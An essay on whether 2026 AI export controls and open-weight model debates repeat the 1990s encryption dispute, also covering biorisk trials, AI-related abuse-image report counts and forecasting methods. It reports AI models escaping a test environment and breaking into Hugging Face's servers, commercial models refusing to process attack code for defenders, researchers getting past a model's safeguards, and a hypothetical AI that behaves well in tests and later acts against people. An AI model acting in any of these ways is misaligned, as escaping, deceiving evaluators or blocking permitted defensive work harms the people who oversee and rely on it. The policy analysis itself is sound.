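In June 2026 the American government placed export controls on two AI models, and commentators immediately compared this to the encryption dispute of the 1990s. Much of the argument concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its answers. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can see how customers use the model and can cut them off. If it publishes the weights, anyone with powerful enough computers can run the model privately and alter it. The maker of an open-weight model is therefore in roughly the same position as a messaging company that uses end-to-end encryption, because neither can see what users do.

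### Those who see the same dispute again

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI policy, gives the usual account, in which US export controls on strong encryption failed because knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software. It predicts that open-weight models will cause the same problem, and adds that experts can move to whichever country rewards them best. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that model weights are more like encryption than centrifuges, because anyone can copy a file, and concludes that governments should regulate the hardware instead.

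Others draw their lesson from the Clipper chip. In *America Should Out-Open China*, published by the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, Peter Van Valkenburgh argues that criminals and hostile states were never going to choose encryption with a spare key, and that a deliberately weakened defensive tool eventually loses to an unrestricted offensive one. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial models, but they refused to process the attack code, so it finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model run on its own machines.

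The example shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but a company can also address this without publishing weights, by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. The Clipper parallel is also only partly right. EncroChat's customers paid for specialist phones, but many ordinary suspects used whatever encryption came with their phones. If attackers are like those ordinary suspects, safeguards on the most popular AI models will stop some of them.

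### The export control of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

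The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, not everything Mythos could do.

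On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. It promised the government early access to test future models. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

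The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export, and that a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still before Congress. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such letters usually concern particular foreign buyers, whereas this one covered every foreigner. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order "standardless". The government never published it, and one of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn it.

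Critics took the episode as proof that restrictions fail. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argued that the 18-day shutdown had helped Chinese developers, since GLM 5.2 came out the day after the order. An article in Foreign Policy in Focus argued that the order had done little for security because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, though an earlier version of Mythos had succeeded more often.

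But the episode is a poor test of the lesson from the 1990s. Officials then were trying to stop copies of encryption software from spreading. In June they restricted a service running on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, and access stopped at once. Tech Policy Press pointed out that export law was written for separate transfers of an identifiable item, not for a service that people can use at any time. The control ended because the company and the government reached an agreement, not because the models had leaked. If Anthropic's tests are right, though, the control did not remove the ability that had alarmed officials.

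The Electronic Frontier Foundation linked the order to its 1990s court cases, which helped establish that computer code is speech. That precedent seems to fit published model weights better than a hosted model, because users of a hosted model receive answers but not the code.

### Why others reject the comparison

A cipher does one thing, and does it no better in 2026 than in 1996. Its harm comes mostly from what it hides, though ransomware is the main exception. AI models, by contrast, gain abilities with each generation and can act on their own, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

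Ciphers are also easy to make. The instructions for a strong one fit on a page, and a good programmer can turn them into software on an ordinary computer, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. Publishing a model's weights does not give others the ability to make a better one, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) explain in *Open-Access AI*. Users can adjust the model with further training, but they cannot rebuild it without the original data.

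The two cases differ most in the harms people fear. Police feared losing access to criminals' communications, and inferred that people would come to harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that an AI model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. Others fear an AI system that acts against people and that nobody can stop. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2024) judged that the national security risks of spreading encryption were probably smaller than those people were considering for AI. He also found that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed than those for nuclear war. A larger feared harm makes ignoring a correct warning more harmful, but it does not make the warning more likely to be correct.

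### Whether AI can be contained

The comparison with encryption holds for model weights that a company has already published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Zimmermann's PGP could not be withdrawn either once it was on the internet.

It is less clear that the comparison holds for model weights that companies keep secret. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett expects attempts to guard them to fail, as AT&T's attempt to guard the source code of its Unix operating system did. AT&T licensed the code to universities under strict terms, but people copied it anyway, and the free system Linux eventually displaced Unix. But a rival that steals a model's weights gets only that model, and would still need chips to train the next one.

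Amodei therefore wants to control the chips. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he argued that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He acknowledged a weakness in this approach, distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Distillation needs far less computing power, and he thought it could bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones.

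Events that month suggested that both barriers can be bypassed. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones. Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on an industrial scale and of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Stout concludes that export controls achieve a delay at best, which is all the NSA had expected from the encryption controls. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that closed models lead open ones by about six months.

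The evidence in 2026 therefore supports the comparison for AI abilities that are about a year old, but counts against it for the newest models. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure the length of that lead on the same tests every year and have a reliable count of the chips Chinese companies obtain. If the lead shrinks even when governments enforce the chip controls well, the comparison with encryption holds. If it grows as training gets more expensive, scarce hardware is limiting the spread of AI in a way it never limited encryption.

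### Who gains from wide access

Encryption protects everyone who uses it, and a thief's encrypted phone does not make anyone else's phone less secure. An AI model that finds software flaws helps both defenders, who can fix them, and attackers, who can exploit them.

After Kimi K3 appeared, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Their letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, compares open models to open-source software, on which generations of American engineers built their businesses. Amodei did not sign. He wrote that he had never sought a ban, but he disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone make a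 biological weapon quickly, while a defence would take years.

Both positions suit the companies that hold them. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The industry's estimates of lost encryption sales are a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain or lose.

In computer security, the evidence of 2026 leans slightly towards openness. Besides the Hugging Face case, there is R Street's report that two security firms used older open models to match Mythos's results on the same programs. The firms had an advantage, though, because they knew which programs to search. Researchers could settle the question by measuring whether software makers fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them in the months after each release of a powerful open model.

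No public evidence settles the question for biology. Controlled trials could measure how much a model helps people in a laboratory, and researchers could compare that gain with the time needed to produce a vaccine.

### What can be undone

Companies can withdraw encryption, as Instagram did and as Apple did in Britain. A hosted AI model is just as easy to withdraw, as Anthropic showed on 12 June.

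Nobel and colleagues note that once a model's weights are published, a determined user can strip out its safeguards for less than $200, and the maker cannot put them back. An old model does not improve, so defenders with newer models may become able to counter it, but its dangerous knowledge stays available.

The harms also differ in permanence. Police who cannot read a message may solve the case another way, but nobody can reverse deaths from a pandemic. This difference supports those who reject the comparison, although AI has not caused such a disaster. Özcan and colleagues rightly warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse does not show that open models are safe, but it does not show that they are dangerous either.

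Testing models for dangerous abilities before release would help show how far the comparison holds. So would proof that developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that later training cannot restore it. Amodei mentions training models in separable parts as one promising method, though research on it is at an early stage.

### What replaces a lost safeguard

Police who lost access to messages already had metadata and workarounds. A company that hosts an AI model can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Stout thinks these companies are the best placed to stop abuse. If someone runs an open model privately, none of these safeguards apply, and society has to rely on other defenses, such as better-protected software and DNA manufacturers that check their orders.

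Alexander expects the six-month lead to be a safeguard, since better closed models could warn of dangers and help people prepare. He also expects AI to make attacks slightly deadlier before it makes them vastly deadlier, so governments would react to a first small disaster. As evidence, he cites a list of bioterrorist incidents with a median death toll of zero. But a median is a poor guide to the rare large attacks that people fear. He acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not come first.

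The encryption record gives another reason to doubt that a small disaster would reliably lead governments to act. Congress did not pass an access law after San Bernardino or Pensacola, and Salt Typhoon led to no lasting rules. Governments may react more strongly to an attack that AI plainly caused.

So far the facts count against the comparison, because many of the substitutes for AI safeguards are still weak or untested. Governments could test these substitutes by running exercises where the attackers have an unrestricted model and counting how many attacks are stopped.

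### Why one case is not a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. People who say that restrictions on AI will fail because those on encryption did are using a group of one. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how little that supports. If a forecaster starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees $k$ failures in $n$ cases, the chance that the next case fails is:

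$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One failure in one case gives an estimated failure rate of 67%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 97%. Whether the encryption controls failed is also open to dispute, because they delayed the spread of encryption without stopping it. If delay counts as success, the estimate falls to 33%.

Vermeer's study describes four attempts to restrict a technology. He also covers the internet, which the government mostly chose not to restrict.

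| Restriction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Limits on nuclear weapons | Dozens of countries could have acquired them, but only ten did |
| Pause on some gene-splicing experiments, 1970s | Scientists everywhere observed it until they had agreed safety rules |
| Export controls on encryption | Determined users got it anyway, though its spread was probably slower |
| Limits on editing human embryos | A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 |

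The estimated chance of failure in the next case is 50% if encryption and embryo editing both count as failures, and 33% if encryption counts as a success. Neither figure is very reliable, because four cases are very few and Vermeer chose technologies that people were already citing as models for AI.

He thinks rules like those for nuclear technology may work if dangerous AI needs costly hardware that governments can track. If anyone can build it on ordinary computers, he warns against relying on control of model weights and software, and suggests that governments and researchers build shared norms, as scientists did for gene splicing.

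## Lessons for forecasting harm from AI

Each mistake in the encryption record suggests a rule for anyone forecasting harm from AI.

| Rule | Encryption error behind it |
|---|---|
| State the claim, the measure and the date | Denning's warning gave no threshold and no date |
| Separate a lost safeguard from the harm that may follow | Freeh inferred a collapse in crime-fighting from unreadable wiretaps |
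| Count with a sound denominator | The FBI counted some locked phones more than once |
| Ask what will replace the safeguard | Freeh called key recovery the only viable way to timely evidence |
| Name the condition | Clipper's opponents didn't define what "go forward" meant |
| Forecast over several time spans | Nearly everyone expected encryption to spread sooner |
| Discount interested sources on every side | Companies that wanted the export controls gone paid for the best-known estimate of lost sales |

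### AI-generated images of child abuse

In July 2025 The New York Times reported that the CyberTipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline described AI-generated abuse images as "flooding the internet", and the press release for a Senate bill repeated the warning. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on the reporting form. Six months later, Bloomberg found that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images, as Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon had scanned pictures from the public web before training its models on them, and had reported apparent matches with known abuse images.

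NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, 22 times the 2024 figure, and 1.1 million of them came from Amazon. When Amazon had people check its reports of abuse images, they found that 99.6% were false alarms. The company confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the rest. Without the withdrawn reports, the CyberTipline's total for 2025 drops from 21.3 million to about 20.2 million, slightly below the 2024 total.

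Forecasters who want to know how much offenders use AI need a narrower count than the headline figure. NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse images. The headline figure is about eight times as large, roughly the same ratio as in the highest estimate of the FBI's overcount of locked phones. Even 182,000 may overstate how many images were made, because NCMEC puts only a little over 7,000 reports in its category for users who generated or possessed them. Most of the others seem to have been attempts.

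The growth rate is unknown. The 67,000 reports of 2024 may include up to 31,000 from Amazon, and NCMEC's yearly totals don't separate reports about offenders from reports of images found in training data. Anyone who thinks the problem is doubling every year could make a checkable forecast that NCMEC will count more than 14,000 reports of users generating or possessing such images in 2026.

Investigators have identified more than 275 victims in AI-generated abuse images since 2023, which is the figure closest to actual harm. That is a minimum, since investigators fail to identify many victims and may mistake a realistic fake for a photograph.

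The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) notes that Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. NCMEC still complained publicly that Amazon's reports gave police nothing to act on, and criticism of a funder deserves extra weight. I would give Amazon's review less weight, because the company checked its own work and the result clears its models. An outsider could settle the matter by checking a random sample of the withdrawn reports.

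### What the biology trial rules out

Anthropic's safety policy requires stricter safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use biological weapons. The company began applying them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. The policy doesn't put a number on "significantly", so outsiders can't easily check the company's judgment. Some developers may also have set the bar too high. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* criticizes company thresholds for starting to exceed the scores of real virologists, who have enough skill to do serious harm.

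That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues directly tested how much AI helps beginners with lab work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Participants received goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease.

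Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

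Other results suggest that AI gave modest help. Of the people with AI, 69% grew cells successfully, versus 55% of those without it. The share of people who reached a given step was also higher with AI for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

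The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold gain for beginners using mid-2025 models. It can't exclude a doubling, and it did not test trained biologists or later models. Participants also had an easier task than an attacker would, because they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work to prevent pandemics. The Forum might prefer a small effect and Sentinel Bio a large one. The researchers limited the influence of these preferences by registering their main measure in advance and having staff judge samples without knowing which group had produced them.

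Estimates of how much AI helps beginners with biology depend heavily on what is measured. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology problems solved at a computer. Whether AI also greatly helps beginners with lab work is unproven. Sceptics should be equally careful when they cite studies that found no effect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that earlier studies comparing AI with internet access found no significant increase in risk, but one of them had only 45 participants, too few to detect anything except a large effect.

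### Forecasts that met their outcome

The trial also produced one of the few scored forecasts about AI misuse. Before anyone knew the result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

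| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be chance. The ranking also depends on the measure. The virologists greatly overestimated how often beginners would succeed, but their two figures imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters' figures imply a doubling.

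Experts had underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In an earlier survey, most expected AI to reach certain biological abilities between 2030 and 2040. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model could already match top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. People in Hong's trial could use o3, yet forecasters had overestimated how much a model would help beginners in the lab.

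More skill does not translate directly into more outbreaks either. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's result. The median rose to 0.7% when they were asked to suppose that 25% of people with AI succeeded in a repeat trial and only 5% of the others did. The forecasters only slightly more than doubled their original estimate of the risk, even though success would be five times as common with AI.

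Part of the reason is that other safeguards would remain. In the earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts put the yearly risk of a comparable epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several named abilities. They thought that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, together with safeguards on the models, would bring the risk back close to 0.3%. A forecast that leaves out such substitutes applies only if nobody reacts.

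### A cyberattack forecast with a hidden condition

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of at least 95%. The centre later counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. If those counts show that the forecast was correct, its Brier score at 95% is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, where 0 is perfect.

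The forecast was about AI's effect, but the count includes attacks by criminals who may not have used AI. Other evidence on impact is mixed, since ransomware gangs claimed many more attacks in 2025 while victims paid less. Scoring the forecast properly would require an estimate of how many attacks would have happened without AI. A better forecast would have specified a measure that depends more directly on AI, such as the share of investigated break-ins in which attackers used a model to write the code.

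### When a low count is weak evidence

The FBI's critics relied on the low wiretap count for 2015 just before the failures multiplied. Hong's trial could mislead in the same way if people assume its 2025 result still holds in 2026.

The research group METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. It times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and works out the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5, which participants in Hong's trial could use in the last two weeks, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.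 The 27-hour figure is about 12 times GPT-5's, though the two sets of tasks differ.

A software measure can't show how much better a model has become at helping someone keep cells alive. Even for software, it needs careful interpretation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that the time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

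AI's gains are smaller on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's time horizon measure with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

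A corrected forecast can overshoot. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, probably between 15 and 40. After a new model reached about 12 hours by March, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). With a month left in the year, METR's figure is 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast and far below the revised one. Even if that figure is too low by a factor of 2.3, the horizon would be only 62 hours. METR has changed its tasks since then, so Cotra could still be right about the old kind of task.

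This uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 89 hours after one year, compared with about 270 hours at the faster recent rate. After three years, the faster projection would be 29 times the slower one. A forecaster could therefore give a fairly narrow range for 2027 but would need a very wide one for 2029.

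### One contested claim, written out in full

AI Frontiers states that publicly available models with virologists' skills "increase biorisk by orders of magnitude". Two orders of magnitude would be a hundredfold increase, which nobody can check directly because the starting risk is a guess. Parry's forecasters gave the claim little support. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 1.3% even if half the participants in a future trial succeeded, about four times their original estimate. But the original estimate already included whatever risk AI had added by then.

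People who disagree about the claim could instead forecast a result that it makes more likely.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Public AI models give beginners large practical help with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus |
| Condition | Researchers repeat Hong's trial with the same three core tasks, eight weeks, at least 75 people in each group, and models that were public on 1 January 2027, with safety filters off |
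| Measure | The share of each group that completes all three tasks, as judged by staff who don't know who had AI |
| Threshold | The share with AI is at least 15 percentage points higher than the share without |
| Date | The researchers publish by 31 December 2028 |
| If nobody runs the trial | The forecast cannot be scored, and all bets are off |

In 2025, the median forecaster expected a gap of 15 points, between 12% and 27%. If AI made no difference and about 7% of each group succeeded, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in a thousand.

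Someone who believes that today's models let beginners acquire dangerous skills should assign this a probability of at least 60%, while someone who cites Hong's trial as reassurance about current models should be willing to go as low as 10%. Parry's forecasters should go lower than that, since they expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Suppose the two camps trade a ticket at $35 that pays $100 if the gap appears. The worried buyer, who puts the chance of a gap at 60%, expects to gain $25, and so does the sceptical seller, who puts it at 10%. If the gap appears, the buyer's Brier score is 0.16 and the seller's is 0.81. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.01.

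Each camp might have a reason to decline. The worried camp could argue that the danger comes from people who already work with viruses, the group AI Frontiers has in mind. If so, they should propose the same trial with trained biologists and name a threshold for it. Sceptics could argue that laboratory skill alone doesn't cause outbreaks. If so, they should state in advance which result would change their view, because otherwise they could dismiss any result.

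### Disasters that have never happened

Many people who worry about AI object that the harm they fear most has no track record. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and forecasters can't become well calibrated on an event that might happen only once and leave nobody alive to check their forecasts. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) adds that an estimate of a rare disaster holds only if the argument behind it is correct. If a calculation gives odds of one in a billion, but the reasoning has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters far more than the calculated odds.

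Paid forecasters have not agreed on such risks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 170 people, half superforecasters and half specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats their forecasts as the best available for biological catastrophes, but acknowledges that the two groups disagreed substantially.

A disaster usually depends on earlier steps, which people can forecast. *Probing the Improbable* suggests checking whether a theory of rare disasters also correctly predicts the number of smaller, more common ones. For biological weapons, forecasters can predict the results of laboratory trials, how many DNA suppliers check their orders, and how often investigators find that a would-be attacker used AI.

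Forecasters can also use such signs to check their estimates of the disaster itself. A forecaster who would raise her estimate after a bad result must, to be consistent, lower it after a good one. Suppose she puts the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.3%, would raise it to 0.7% if a trial showed large gains from AI, and gives that result a 10% chance. If the trial shows no such gains, she has to lower the risk to about 0.26%, because 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.26 is about 0.3.

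Skill at predicting near-term signs may settle little about the risk of disaster. Parry's forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%. A sign can also appear without the harm, as when police ran into wiretaps they couldn't read but went on solving murders. And some feared failures might give no earlier sign. For example, an AI system might behave well in every test and then act against people once it can. Forecasters who expect that kind of failure should say so and name any evidence that would lower their estimate.
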